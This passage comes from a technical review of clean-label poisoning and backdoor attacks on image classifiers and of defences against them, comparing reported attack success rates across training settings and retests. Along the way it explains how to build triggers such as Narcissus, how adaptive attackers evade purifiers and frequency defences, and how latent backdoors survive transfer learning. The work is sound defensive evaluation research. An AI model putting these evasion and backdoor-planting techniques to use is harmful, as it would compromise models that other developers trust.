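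Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, gave the attacker less information and got a higher score. Sleeper Agent's surrogate trains on data from all classes, which someone who contributes only their own photographs to a face-recognition dataset would not have. The Narcissus attacker has examples of one class, plus public pictures from unrelated classes. The attacker trains a surrogate $f_{sur}$ on the public pictures, fine-tunes it on the chosen class $t$, and looks for a single pattern that makes every picture of that class look more typical:

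$$\rho^*=\arg\min_{\|\rho\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{x\in D_t}L\big(f_{sur}(x+\rho),\,t\big),$$

where $D_t$ is the set of examples from the class. With 25 poisons at 16/255, which is 0.05 per cent of CIFAR-10, the ASR was 97.36 per cent. Sleeper Agent managed 6 per cent with the same number of poisons.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the pattern transfers well because it points towards the inside of the class. That direction depends mainly on what the class looks like and less on a particular network's decision boundaries. The high score also needs qualification because the attacker tripled the trigger's strength at test time, to 48/255, and the CIFAR-10 experiments all targeted one class, birds. Bhat and colleagues found very large differences between classes when they ran Narcissus with ten different triggers.

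We can therefore infer little about an attack's strength from its black-box label. Narcissus is made without the victim's weights or most of its data, yet it succeeds far more often than the benchmark's backdoors do with the exact extractor.

### Why a defended score needs an undefended one

A low attack success rate is evidence that a defence works only if the attack succeeds more often without the defence. Convex Polytope succeeds in 0.67 per cent of from-scratch trials on CIFAR-10, so testing a defence that did nothing would still give a success rate below 1 per cent. Readers can tell that such a defence had no effect only if the report also gives the rate without it.

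The undefended score has to come from the same setting as the defended one, because small changes can have a large effect. When Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the clean-label backdoor's original conditions, it worked in 86 per cent of trials. The success rate fell to 10 per cent when they halved the perturbation limit to 8/255, and to 1 per cent when they kept the original limit but normalised the pictures and added random crops and flips. An evaluator who compared the published 86 per cent with a defended score from ordinary training would credit the defence with a drop caused by the normalisation, crops and flips.

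Training length and perturbation size also affect the score. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* reports that Gradient Matching succeeded in 25 per cent of trials after 40 epochs and 45 per cent after 200, on the same poisoned datasets. With perturbations of 16/255, it reached 90 per cent in 40 epochs. A defended score of 10 per cent would be a modest improvement on 25 per cent but a very large one on 90. The paper gives an undefended score alongside each defended one, so readers can compare them.

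Abad and colleagues found that many papers leave out the undefended score, which matters even for a strong attack. In their own experiments without any defence, Narcissus reached an ASR of 47 to 84 per cent on CIFAR-100, depending on the architecture, but stayed below 0.2 per cent on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and below 2 per cent on the much larger ImageNet-1K. One reason for the low ImageNet-1K score may be that a clean-label attacker can poison only one class, which is about 0.1 per cent of that dataset. Any defence would appear to defeat Narcissus on MNIST and ImageNet-1K. Similarly, a detector that doesn't flag a model on which the attack never worked has not missed a backdoor.

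### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker changes the attack to suit the defence. Zeng and colleagues give an example that needs no access to the victim. The ordinary Narcissus trigger contains a lot of fine, high-frequency detail, which a defence can use to identify it. To evade such a defence, the attacker removes this detail with a low-pass filter after every optimisation step. Zeng and colleagues report that the frequency-based defence is inadequate against the resulting smooth trigger.

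Against a purifier, the attacker could put the purifier inside the optimisation. If $P$ is the purifier and $f$ the frozen extractor, the feature-collision objective becomes

$$\min_{x_p}\;\|f(P(x_p))-f(x_t)\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x_p-x_b\|_\infty\le 8/255 .$$

The attacker now wants the picture's features to collide with the target's after purification, and it doesn't matter where they lie beforehand. If the purifier adds random noise, the attacker would average the objective over many runs of the purifier. An ordinary white-box attack leaves $P$ out of the objective, so it tests the purifier only on perturbations that weren't designed to survive purification.

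*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* assumes a stronger attacker than it tests. Its worst-case attacker knows the architecture, the training procedure and the defence, and in linear transfer also the extractor's weights, but cannot influence the starting weights or the order of the data. The experiments, however, use existing attacks such as Gradient Matching, Bullseye Polytope and Sleeper Agent, which were not designed to defeat EPIC, the paper's filter.

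The paper addresses adaptive attacks with arguments rather than experiments. EPIC selects representative examples of each class by their gradients, assigns every other example to its nearest representative, and drops any representative that has no other examples assigned to it, so effective poisons would have to form clusters to survive. The paper argues that making poisons whose gradients stay similar throughout training would take too much computation to be practical and might weaken the attack. It also argues that starting from similar pictures would not produce clusters, but leaves open whether an attacker could find better starting pictures by optimisation.

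The argument about how much computation an attacker needs is more convincing for from-scratch training than for linear transfer. With a frozen extractor, two poisons with the same features and label have the same gradient at every step, so an attacker would not need to simulate training to keep them together. If the attacker could make poisons in closely matched pairs, each might keep the other from being alone in its cluster. The paper does not test whether a perturbation limit of 8/255 is large enough to make such pairs.

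Abad and colleagues report that about 58 per cent of the 183 defence papers consider an adaptive attacker (67 per cent at security conferences and 55 per cent at AI conferences). Yet they write in their introduction that researchers almost never test defences against attackers who know the mechanism. These statements are consistent only if "consider" includes papers that discuss such an attacker without running the attack.

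### Is a white-box attacker realistic?

Several of the researchers who build these attacks doubt that real attackers would know so much. Schwarzschild and colleagues call black-box testing one of the most realistic tests of the threat. Souri and colleagues similarly argue that when victims scrape data from the web and train their own networks, an outsider would not know the architecture or the training procedure. Zeng and colleagues go further and object to giving the attacker data from every class. On this view, Bullseye Polytope's 85 per cent greatly exaggerates the danger, and a defence that lowers it may protect against a threat that few people face.

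The objection is weaker for linear transfer than for training from scratch. Many developers download a pre-trained network from a public repository such as Hugging Face, and an attacker can download the same file. The attacker then has the exact extractor if they correctly guess which popular network the victim chose. An attacker who cannot guess can make the poisons using several candidate networks at once.

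Defenders of white-box tests also reply that the setting gives a worst case. An attacker can always ignore information, so the best possible attack with the extractor's weights is at least as strong as the best possible attack without them. A defence that stopped the stronger attack would also stop the weaker one. But evaluators run published attacks, and nobody knows how close those come to the best possible one. Abad and colleagues warn that defences that work under difficult conditions do not always work under easier ones. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, one clustering defence left BadNets, among the oldest and simplest backdoors, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 93.8 per cent.

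The worst case is also specific to one way of training, so a white-box transfer test doesn't bound how much damage Gradient Matching or Narcissus can do to a victim trained from scratch. And if the attacker knows the extractor but not the defence, an attacker who knows both could be stronger.

Black-box tests, with poisons made on several networks, give a better estimate of the risk from an outside attacker. White-box transfer is more useful for finding out whether a purifier has removed the poison, because the attack works so well without a defence. Bullseye Polytope's white-box score on CIFAR-10 is more than 80 points above chance, while its black-box score is only about 6 points above, which makes it hard to tell a good purifier from a poor one.

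## Do defences keep their scores when the setting changes?

A low attack success rate is a result for one combination of attack, training method and defence strength. People who reuse a defence or a defended dataset usually change at least one of the three, so the most informative results come from testing the same defence in several settings.

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) introduced a defence that later papers call adversarial poisoning. At each training step, the trainer randomly splits a small batch into mock poisons and mock targets and picks a wrong label for the targets. The trainer then perturbs the mock poisons with a few steps of a known attack, such as Gradient Matching, so that learning from them would push the targets towards the wrong label. The model then trains on both groups with their correct labels, which should gradually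 make it insensitive to such perturbations. Geiping and colleagues run five attack steps per batch, compared with 250 in the original attack. They argue that a short attack is still strong because the trainer can aim it at the model's current weights, while a real attacker has only a surrogate model.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, purify the training set with an off-the-shelf diffusion model. They first add noise to each picture $x$:

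$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon,\qquad \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}=\sigma^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise in a single pass. Dividing the first equation by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ gives $x+\sigma\epsilon$, so $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise relative to the picture. A larger $\sigma$ drowns out more of the poison and also more of the picture.

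The table compares these two defences with EPIC, PureGen and PureVQ-GAN. The victim models were trained on CIFAR-10 unless a row gives another dataset. The label "historical" marks results from before 2025.

| Defence | Reported by | Attack and setting | Trials | Attack success, undefended → defended | Clean accuracy, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC (historical) | *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* | Gradient Matching, from scratch | 100 | 45% → 1% | 94.95% → 90.26% |
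| | | Sleeper Agent, from scratch | 20 datasets, 1,000 triggered pictures each | 78.54% → 11.55% | 94.42% → 88.28% |
| | | Bullseye Polytope, white-box linear transfer | 100 | 86% → 1% | 94.69% → 94.80% |
| | | Feature Collision, white-box linear transfer | 20 | 40% → 0% | 94.68% → 94.81% |
| | | Bullseye Polytope, fine-tuning | 20 | 80% → 0% | 92.24% → 92.38% |
| Adversarial poisoning, strength 0.5 (historical) | *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* | Gradient Matching at 8/255, from scratch, 40 epochs | 100 | 25% → 1% | 92.48% → 90.67% |
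| | | Gradient Matching at 16/255, from scratch, 40 epochs | 20 | 90% → 10% | 92.01% → 90.58% |
| | | Bullseye Polytope, from scratch, TinyImageNet | 10 | 40% → 0% | 61.80% → 53.54% |
| PureGen, energy-based (historical) | Bhat and colleagues | Gradient Matching, from scratch | 100 | 44% → 1% | 94.84% → 92.98% |
| | | Bullseye Polytope, fine-tuning | 50 | 46% → 0% | 89.84% → 87.52% |
| | | Bullseye Polytope, black-box linear transfer | about 48 | 93.75% → 0% | 83.59% → 92.38% |
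| | | Bullseye Polytope, white-box linear transfer | 100 | 98% → 6% | 70.09% → 64.98% |
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 0.1 (historical) | Hong and colleagues | Bullseye Polytope at 16/255, white-box transfer | 100 | 100% → 0% | 93.5% → 93.3% |
| | | Gradient Matching at 16/255, white-box, from scratch | 100 | 65% → 9% | 92.3% → 86.5% |
| | | Sleeper Agent at 16/255, white-box, from scratch | 100 | 35% → 17% | 92.4% → 86.1% |
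| PureVQ-GAN (2025) | Branch and colleagues | Gradient Matching, from scratch | not stated | 44% → 0% | 94.84% → 92.80% |
| | | Bullseye Polytope, fine-tuning | not stated | 46% → 0% | 89.84% → 91.43% |

PureGen got the worst of its four scores on the white-box linear test, but diffusion denoising did better in transfer than from scratch. Neither setting is always harder for a defence, partly because the attack changes with the setting.

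The comparison in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* tests the adversarial poisoning defence only when training from scratch, although Geiping and colleagues also intend it for fine-tuning and partial retraining. The defence is sensitive to the size of the perturbation. At 16/255, Gradient Matching still succeeded in 35 per cent of trials against the weakest version. Only the strongest version reduced this to zero, and clean accuracy fell to 87.97 per cent. The defence is also slower than EPIC, taking seven hours on TinyImageNet compared with one.

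Ordinary adversarial training, a related defence, perturbs each training picture to make it harder to classify correctly, without simulating a poisoning attack. When Hong and colleagues used it to train models from scratch, Gradient Matching succeeded in only 2 per cent of trials. That good score did not carry over to transfer learning, where Bullseye Polytope still succeeded in 96 per cent. The researchers suggest that the poisons are already adversarial examples, so the training adds little to them. They also suspect that adversarial poisoning could overfit to whichever attack it trains with, but did not test this.

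EPIC and adversarial poisoning act during one training run and leave the dataset unchanged, so a good score describes a model trained with the defence on. The next developer who trains on the same files without the defence faces the full attack. Purifiers could protect later developers too, because a developer can purify the dataset once and pass on the new files.

### The same compression in different settings

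JPEG compression is useful for comparing settings because the evaluator can hold its strength fixed. Bhat and colleagues tested it on ResNet-18 at four quality levels, where a lower number means heavier compression. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

| JPEG quality | Gradient Matching, from scratch | Bullseye Polytope, fine-tuning | Bullseye Polytope, black-box linear | Bullseye Polytope, white-box linear |
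|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 44 | 46 | 93.75 | 98 |
| 85 | 5 | – | 54.17 | 51 |
| 75 | 2 | 4 | 16.67 | 36 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

With training from scratch, compression at quality 85 cut the attack's success rate from 44 to 5 per cent, but in both linear tests more than half the attacks still worked. The gap was wider on MobileNetV2, where at quality 75 the attack succeeded 1 per cent of the time with training from scratch and 68.75 per cent in linear transfer. These results show that a from-scratch score is a poor guide to whether a purifier is strong enough for linear transfer. The comparisons use different poisons as well as different training, so they don't prove that the same compressed dataset would give both results.

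The table has no entry for quality 85 in fine-tuning because the paper's figures for it are probably a copying error. The paper gives 5 per cent success and 93.43 per cent accuracy, exactly the same as for Gradient Matching from scratch. A success rate of 5 per cent is also impossible with fifty trials, since the rate must be a multiple of 2 per cent.

The main results table in the PureGen paper has one row for JPEG, which combines several quality levels. Bhat and colleagues chose the level separately for each attack and setting to get the best protection without a large loss of accuracy. They used quality 75 for Narcissus with training from scratch, 50 for Bullseye Polytope in fine-tuning and 25 in both linear tests. A developer who compresses a dataset once, before knowing how others will use it, has to choose one level.

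PureGen's strength also varies between settings. The energy-based version ran for 150 steps before from-scratch training, 500 before linear transfer and 1,000 before fine-tuning. Bhat and colleagues chose 150 because a purified poison becomes closer to the original clean picture than to the poisoned one at roughly that point. The scores of 1 per cent from scratch and 6 per cent in white-box transfer therefore come from purifiers of different strengths. Nobody trained a linear head on data purified for 150 steps, although anyone who downloaded the from-scratch dataset and used it for transfer would be doing this.

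The 6 per cent may be due to chance rather than residual poison. By the earlier calculation, about 4 per cent of targets would get the attacker's label by chance at a clean accuracy of 64.98 per cent. The diffusion version of PureGen scored 9 per cent and JPEG scored 8 per cent, compared with about 5 and 5.5 per cent, respectively, expected by chance.

The black-box linear test also gave an odd result, with clean accuracy rising by almost nine points after purification. The test used 500 training pictures, 50 of them poisons. If the classes were of equal size, the poisons would have filled one class completely, leaving the head with no normal example of it. Losing a class would lower accuracy by about ten points, which is close to the observed rise. An owner might notice such a loss, so the attack is less stealthy than its label suggests. The recovery is still good evidence that the purifier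 made the pictures usable again.

A larger attack can defeat the same purifier even when the training method stays the same. When models were trained from scratch and Narcissus used a perturbation of 8/255, the average attack success rate (ASR) with the energy-based version rose from 1.59 per cent with 1 per cent of the pictures poisoned to 52.48 per cent with 10 per cent poisoned. With the diffusion version, the ASR at 10 per cent poisoning was only 6.38 per cent. When the attacker also doubled the perturbation to 16/255, the ASR was 77.5 per cent with the energy-based version and 69.38 per cent with the diffusion version. Alternating the two purifiers lowered the ASR only to 53.79 per cent.

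Filters can also do worse in transfer even when they find most of the poisons. Hong and colleagues tested Deep kNN, which removes pictures whose labels differ from those of their nearest neighbours in feature space. In the Bullseye Polytope test, it removed 431 of 500 poisons, but the attack still succeeded in 25 per cent of trials. A few dozen remaining poisons can be enough for the attack to work, which fits the earlier finding that most poisons in linear transfer are effective.

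### What stronger denoising costs

Diffusion denoising shows most clearly how accuracy can depend on the setting. These are the results of Hong and colleagues for white-box attacks with perturbations of up to 16/255:

| σ | Bullseye Polytope, transfer: attack success | Clean accuracy | Gradient Matching, from scratch: attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoising | 100% | 93.5% | 65% | 92.3% |
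| 0.1 | 0% | 93.3% | 9% | 86.5% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 92.7% | 3% | 71.9% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 90.8% | 9% | 46.0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 87.6% | 7% | 41.3% |

In transfer, the lightest denoising ($\sigma=0.1$) stops the attack and barely lowers accuracy. When the model is trained from scratch, the same setting leaves attack success at 9 per cent, and the next stronger setting lowers accuracy by another 15 points. Attack success then rises again at $\sigma=0.5$ despite the stronger denoising, probably because the model has become so inaccurate. With 46 per cent accuracy, about 6 per cent of targets would receive the attacker's label by chance. At $\sigma=0.1$, chance accounts for only 1.5 of the 9 points, so some of the poison probably survived.

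The type of perturbation limit also matters. A per-pixel limit caps the change to each pixel separately, whereas a limit on the Euclidean norm caps the total change to the image and lets the attacker concentrate it. Under a Euclidean limit that Hong and colleagues consider comparable, denoising at $\sigma=0.1$ lowered Gradient Matching's success rate only from 71 to 54 per cent, and Sleeper Agent's rose from 40.5 to 66.5 per cent. At $\sigma=0.25$ the rates fell to 10 and 19.5 per cent, but accuracy dropped by 20 points. An evaluator who had tested only transfer would have chosen $\sigma=0.1$ and wrongly judged it sufficient.

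These scores are not certified, despite the word "certified" in the paper's title. To get a guarantee, the defender trains many models on differently noised copies of the data and takes a majority vote. The guarantee holds only if the total change to the training set, measured over all the pictures together, stays within a limit called the certified radius. Hong and colleagues mention a radius of 0.1 for transfer. A single picture at the 16/255 limit can change by about 3.5 on the same scale ($16/255\times\sqrt{3072}$), and the attacker can change 500 pictures. Hong and colleagues acknowledge a very large gap between what they can certify and what stops existing attacks. Either the attacks are far from optimal or the guarantee is too cautious.

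### EPIC in other hands

EPIC has the most consistent record in the first table, but all five of its results there come from the paper that introduced it. Bhat and colleagues retested it and found far less protection. In fine-tuning against Bullseye Polytope, EPIC lowered the attack's success rate only from 46 to 42 per cent (23 to 21 successes in 50 trials), and clean accuracy fell from 89.84 to 81.95 per cent. The original paper had reported a fall in attack success from 80 to 0 per cent with no loss of accuracy.

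The PureVQ-GAN paper by Branch and colleagues also reports the figures of 46 and 42 per cent, but they are probably not a second measurement. Every result in its main table for an undefended model or a competing defence matches the PureGen paper to the last decimal, including the standard deviations, and the two papers share five authors. Branch and colleagues' bibliography doesn't identify which version of EPIC they ran, because its entry for EPIC is an unrelated paper on caching in language models.

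The two tests' results also differ for training from scratch, where they are much easier to compare. Both tests used the 100 poisoned datasets published with Gradient Matching and trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs, and the attack's success rates without a defence were almost identical (45 and 44 per cent). EPIC's main setting is the share of pictures it selects as representatives, or medoids, each time it looks for isolated examples.

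| Share selected as medoids | Original paper: attack success, clean accuracy | Bhat and colleagues: attack success, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3%, 92.50% | 34%, 91.27% |
| 0.2 | 1.0%, 89.71% | 21%, 88.04% |
| 0.3 | 0.7%, 87.05% | 10%, 85.14% |

The accuracies differ by less than 2 points, but at the lowest setting attack success is about 15 times as high in the retest. One possible cause is when EPIC starts dropping pictures. Effective poisons become isolated only after some training, but EPIC has to drop them before the model learns from them. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* therefore starts dropping pictures after 10, 20 or 30 epochs, depending on the share of medoids. Bhat and colleagues tried several selection frequencies and followed earlier training settings with "moderate modifications", but do not say when dropping began. A different starting point or an error in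 either implementation could explain the gap, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell which.

*Have You Poisoned My Data?* found a third pattern. In linear transfer EPIC stopped every attack, but it ruined the model. The table compares the tests of EPIC against Bullseye Polytope with a frozen extractor:

| Tested by | Training pictures for the head | Attack success, undefended → EPIC | Clean accuracy, undefended → EPIC |
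|---|---|---|---|
| *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* | 50,000, white-box | 86% → 1% | 94.69% → 94.80% |
| *Have You Poisoned My Data?* | 500, white-box | 100% → 0% | 89.45% → 70–74% |
| Bhat and colleagues | 500, black-box | 93.75% → 66.67% | 83.59% → 84.34% |
| Bhat and colleagues | benchmark set, white-box | 98% → 63% | 70.09% → 60.86% |

The undefended success rate in the second row is 100 per cent because the paper counts only attacks that worked without a defence. The undefended accuracy in that row comes from a head trained on clean pictures. The row also leaves out the highest medoid share, 0.3, where accuracy fell to between 16 and 25 per cent. Guessing among ten classes would give 10 per cent, so a success rate of zero means little there. If the filter discarded every picture in the attacker's class, the head could not learn to give the attacker's answer, even if the filter had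 not recognised any poison.

The two retests differed from the original result and from each other, so no single correction to the original would match both. In one, EPIC stopped the attack but also removed much of the model's accuracy. In the other, which used the same number of pictures, most attacks still worked and the model kept its accuracy.

### Pictures the network has already seen

*Have You Poisoned My Data?* attributes its disagreement with the original to what it calls an atypical transfer setting. In the original test, the extractor and the victim's head both train on the full CIFAR-10 training set. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* trains its extractor on 4,800 images per class and the head on 50 other images per class.

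The overlap makes the clean-accuracy test much easier to pass. A network trained on CIFAR-10 has already separated those pictures by class in its features, so the new head only has to relearn the classes, which it can do from a small part of the data. The original head reached 94.69 per cent without a defence, about the same as a whole network trained from scratch. EPIC did not reduce accuracy in this setting, but that shows little about how much it would reduce accuracy for a developer with new pictures.

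The amount of data also matters. In linear transfer, EPIC looks for isolated pictures after every epoch. If it drops 3 per cent of the remaining pictures each time, about 30 per cent are left after 40 epochs. With ten classes, that leaves about 1,480 pictures per class from a dataset of 50,000, but only 15 per class from a dataset of 500. Ordinary pictures are also more likely to look isolated in a small class, because it is sparse.

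Overlap may also help the filter by making poisoned pictures stand out. Pictures that the extractor has already learned tend to lie close to others of their class, so a picture that an attacker has moved towards another class would be easier to spot than among unfamiliar pictures, which are more scattered. The papers do not test this. A direct test would keep the number of pictures fixed and change only whether the extractor had seen them.

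The practical objection to the overlapping test is that nobody needs to do the task it represents, since anyone with a network trained on all of CIFAR-10 already has a CIFAR-10 classifier. Transfer learning is for new data, ideally from a somewhat different source. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* therefore also trained an extractor on CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes, and drew the pictures for the head from a part the extractor had not seen. EPIC again stopped every attack, but accuracy fell from 87.83 per cent to about 70 per cent.

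None of this explains the 42 per cent, which is a failure to stop the attack when every layer is trained. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* uses overlap to explain a loss of accuracy with a frozen extractor, and its own attack success was zero. The undefended rates in fine-tuning were 80 and 46 per cent, so the two papers ran substantially different tests. Overlap also cannot account for the large disagreement in training from scratch, which involves no pre-training data.

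Overlap may also make diffusion denoising look better than it is. In Hong and colleagues' transfer tests, victim models kept 87.6 per cent accuracy at $\sigma=1.0$, while models trained from scratch on pictures denoised that heavily reached only 41.3 per cent. The starting network had probably already learned CIFAR-10 and needed little from the damaged pictures. When they started from a network trained on ImageNet instead, accuracy in the Bullseye Polytope test fell from 85.2 to 71.1 per cent at $\sigma=0.1$, and to 48.7 per cent at $\sigma=1.0$. The attack succeeded only 4 per cent of the time on that network without any defence, so the test shows how much denoising reduces accuracy but not how well it protects against the attack.

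A purifier's training data can also include the pictures it later purifies. Bhat and colleagues trained PureGen for CIFAR-10 on other photographs to avoid this overlap. They call a purifier trained on CIFAR-10 itself a "cheating" baseline, because its training data includes clean versions of the poisoned pictures. Branch and colleagues trained PureVQ-GAN on the same poisoned CIFAR-10 set that it then purified. They write that this matches PureGen's protocol, but the PureGen purifiers behind the main results were trained on separate data. Some of PureVQ-GAN's accuracy advantage over PureGen could come from this difference.

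PureVQ-GAN reduces each picture to an 8-by-8 grid of codes, each chosen from 512 entries. Each code takes 9 bits, so the whole picture is reduced from 3,072 bytes to 72. Branch and colleagues report an average signal-to-noise ratio above 40 decibels after purification, which corresponds to a typical error of about 2.5 colour steps out of 255. That accuracy from 72 bytes would be surprising on unfamiliar pictures. The main version has 300 million parameters and might have memorised part of its training set, possibly including some of the poisons. Branch and colleagues argue that the clean pictures, which make up 99 per cent of the set, dominate what the purifier learns. Purifying poisoned pictures that it had never trained on would test that argument.

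### Purifying the test pictures

PureVQ-GAN's main table has no linear-transfer column, although PureGen, on which the method builds, had two and got its worst Bullseye Polytope score in one of them. As mentioned earlier, the method also purifies test pictures, and this can hide a surviving backdoor. Let $P$ be the purifier, $F$ the trained model and $\rho$ the trigger. There are two ways to compute the ASR:

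$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{raw}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\!\left[F(x_j+\rho)=y^{adv}\right],\qquad
\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{purified}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\!\left[F(P(x_j+\rho))=y^{adv}\right].$$

Suppose purifying the training set failed completely and $F$ gives the attacker's label whenever it receives the trigger. The first score is then 100 per cent. But if $P$ erases the trigger from a test picture, $P(x_j+\rho)$ is the same as $P(x_j)$, and $F$ classifies it normally. The second score is then close to zero, even though the model still fully associates the trigger with the attacker's label.

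The second score applies to a system that always runs the purifier first. It no longer applies if someone copies the weights into another product or removes the purifier to save time. An attacker might also strengthen the trigger until part of it survives purification. The Narcissus attack already triples its trigger's strength at test time, which doesn't make the poison any easier to detect during training.

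It is unclear whether Branch and colleagues purified the test pictures before scoring their classifiers. They tell users to purify test pictures in deployment and add in the same passage that one pass was sufficient in the experiments, which suggests that they did. But when they describe the experiments, they say only that the classifiers trained on purified data and that all results used a single pass, which could refer to the training pictures alone. PureGen leaves test pictures untouched, so if Branch and colleagues did purify theirs, the two methods' scores in their table measure different things.

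An evaluator can remove the ambiguity by running the same triggered pictures through the model with and without purification and publishing both attack success rates. If the rate is high without purification and low with it, the model still has its backdoor and the protection comes from the purifier at test time.

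## Does the backdoor survive when the defended model is reused for another task?

A developer who reuses a network by linear transfer keeps its feature extractor and trains a new linear head. If the first owner trained the network on poisoned data and then applied a defence, the owner's attack success rate (ASR) was measured with the old head, which the next developer discards. If the next developer's training data is clean, a backdoor can reach the new model only through the extractor.

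The frozen-network test checks for this:

1. The evaluator removes the last layer of the defended network and freezes the rest.
2. The evaluator trains a new linear head on clean pictures for a second task.
3. The evaluator adds the original trigger to test pictures from the second task and measures the ASR.

Here the extractor is suspect and the training pictures are clean, the reverse of the linear-transfer test of a dataset.

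The second task may not include the attacker's class, for example if that class is "aeroplane" and the new head sorts flowers. The evaluator can instead look for a class to which the head assigns most of the triggered pictures, but should choose that class on one set of pictures and measure the attack success rate (ASR) on another. Choosing and scoring on the same pictures would inflate the result, because with ten classes at least one always receives 10 per cent or more of the predictions.

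### How the trigger affects the new head

Let $f$ be the frozen extractor and $\rho$ the trigger. Adding the trigger to a picture $x$ shifts its features by

$$d(x)=f(x+\rho)-f(x).$$

The new head computes the scores $Wf(x)+b$, so the trigger changes them by $W\,d(x)$. If $w_c$ is the row of weights for class $c$, the model gives the triggered picture the label $t$ when, for every other class $k$,

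$$\big[(w_t-w_k)\cdot f(x)+b_t-b_k\big]+(w_t-w_k)\cdot d(x)>0 .$$

The term in square brackets is class $t$'s lead over class $k$ on the clean image, and the last term is what the trigger adds to that lead. The backdoor transfers to the new task only if the shift $d(x)$ survives the defence and the new head has weights that turn it into a lead for $t$. A defence that repairs only the old head leaves $d(x)$ unchanged.

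### Two ways to misread the score

Suppose an extractor has three features, and the third responds to stripes. The trigger is a striped sticker that still shifts every picture's features by $(0,0,3)$ after the defence. As in the earlier worked example, each new head is the maximum-margin head with no added constant, and the sign of its score gives the answer.

In one task, cats lie at $(2,0,0)$ and dogs at $(0,2,0)$. The head's weights are $(-0.5,0.5,0)$, so the sticker changes no score and the ASR is zero. In another task, plain cups lie at $(2,0,0)$ and striped cups at $(2,0,2)$, and the head's weights are $(-0.5,0,1)$. A plain cup with the sticker scores $-1+3=+2$, so the head classifies it as striped, and the ASR is 100 per cent. An evaluator who tested only cats and dogs would miss the shift, even though none of it had been removed.

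The cup test can also produce a false alarm, because an unpoisoned network may respond to the stripes on the sticker too. If the sticker shifts that network's third feature by 2, a plain cup scores $-1+2=+1$, and the clean network also has an ASR of 100 per cent.

A shift in the features can easily leave a real head's predictions unchanged. By the gradient formula given earlier, a head that starts from zero never gains weight in a direction orthogonal to the features of all its training images. A ten-class head also compares its classes along at most nine independent directions. Since ResNet-18 has 512 features, there are at least 503 independent directions in which a shift doesn't affect how the head compares classes.

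To avoid missing a shift, the evaluator can try several second tasks and measure the length of $d(x)$. Networks scale their features differently, so the evaluator should divide this length by the typical distance between the features of two clean pictures. To avoid a false alarm, the evaluator can repeat the test on a control network of the same design that was never poisoned but went through the same defence, and treat only an ASR above the control's as evidence of a backdoor.

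### Backdoors built for reuse

*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced the latent backdoor, which an attacker designs to pass from a published "teacher" network to the "student" networks that others build from it. The attacker picks a layer that students will probably freeze, then trains the teacher until any picture with the trigger has nearly the same features at that layer as pictures of the target class. The attacker then puts back the teacher's original last layer, which has no output for the target class, so nobody can measure an ASR for that class on the published teacher.

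A student that learns to recognise the target class tends to inherit the backdoor. Triggered pictures have nearly the same features as pictures of the target class, so a head that labels the target correctly will tend to label triggered pictures as the target too. It therefore cannot simply give zero weight to the feature shift caused by the trigger.

| Teacher's task → student's task | Layers frozen | ASR on the student | Student's accuracy, infected teacher | Student's accuracy, clean teacher |
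|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 → digits 5–9 | 3 of 4 | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| German → US traffic signs | 6 of 8 | 100% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces → faces of 65 other people | 14 of 16 | 100% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Faces → irises | 15 of 16 | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The digit and iris students retrained only the last layer, as in the frozen-network test. The attacker used at most 50 pictures of the target. With a single picture, the average attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 46.6 per cent for digits to 92.4 per cent for faces. An attacker who cannot predict which classes a student will include can also plant several backdoors at once. In a test on politicians' faces, the ASR was still 60 per cent with nine targets.

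Yao and colleagues do not report how often the trigger fools students built from a clean teacher. This control is especially important here because the attacker first optimises the trigger on a network that has not yet learned the backdoor, so that triggered pictures already resemble the target. The trigger might therefore fool a clean network too, and some of the measured ASR could come from ordinary sensitivity to the trigger rather than from the backdoor.

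The result also depends on which layers the student trains. In the face task, the attacker planted the backdoor at layer 14, and the ASR fell to zero when the student retrained any earlier layer. The same teacher can therefore produce an ASR of 100 per cent in a frozen-network test and zero after full fine-tuning. But accuracy fell as the students trained more layers.

Repairing the student was less successful. Fine-Pruning removes the neurons that contribute least and then fine-tunes the rest. The ASR began to fall only after Fine-Pruning had removed a quarter of the neurons, and accuracy eventually dropped below 11.5 per cent. Neural Cleanse, a method for reconstructing the trigger from the model's outputs, produced a pattern very different from the real one.

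### Defences against poisoned encoders

In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied newer attacks on encoders, which are feature extractors pre-trained without labels. In the tests closest to the frozen-network test, they froze a poisoned ResNet-18 encoder and trained a three-layer head on clean data. BadEncoder and DRUPE, which fine-tune a trained encoder to add a backdoor aimed at a particular later task, had attack success rates of 80.49 to 99.63 per cent. Three attacks that poison only the pre-training images had rates of 6.54 to 58.46 per cent.

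Some of the low scores are hard to interpret without a clean encoder for comparison. One of the three, CTRL, scored 9.88 per cent on STL-10, a ten-class picture collection on which the head was only 52.15 per cent accurate. By the earlier calculation, about 5.3 per cent of pictures from other classes would get the attacker's label even without the trigger. CTRL also works only when the later task shares its labels with the pre-training data, so a test on an unrelated task would not reveal it.

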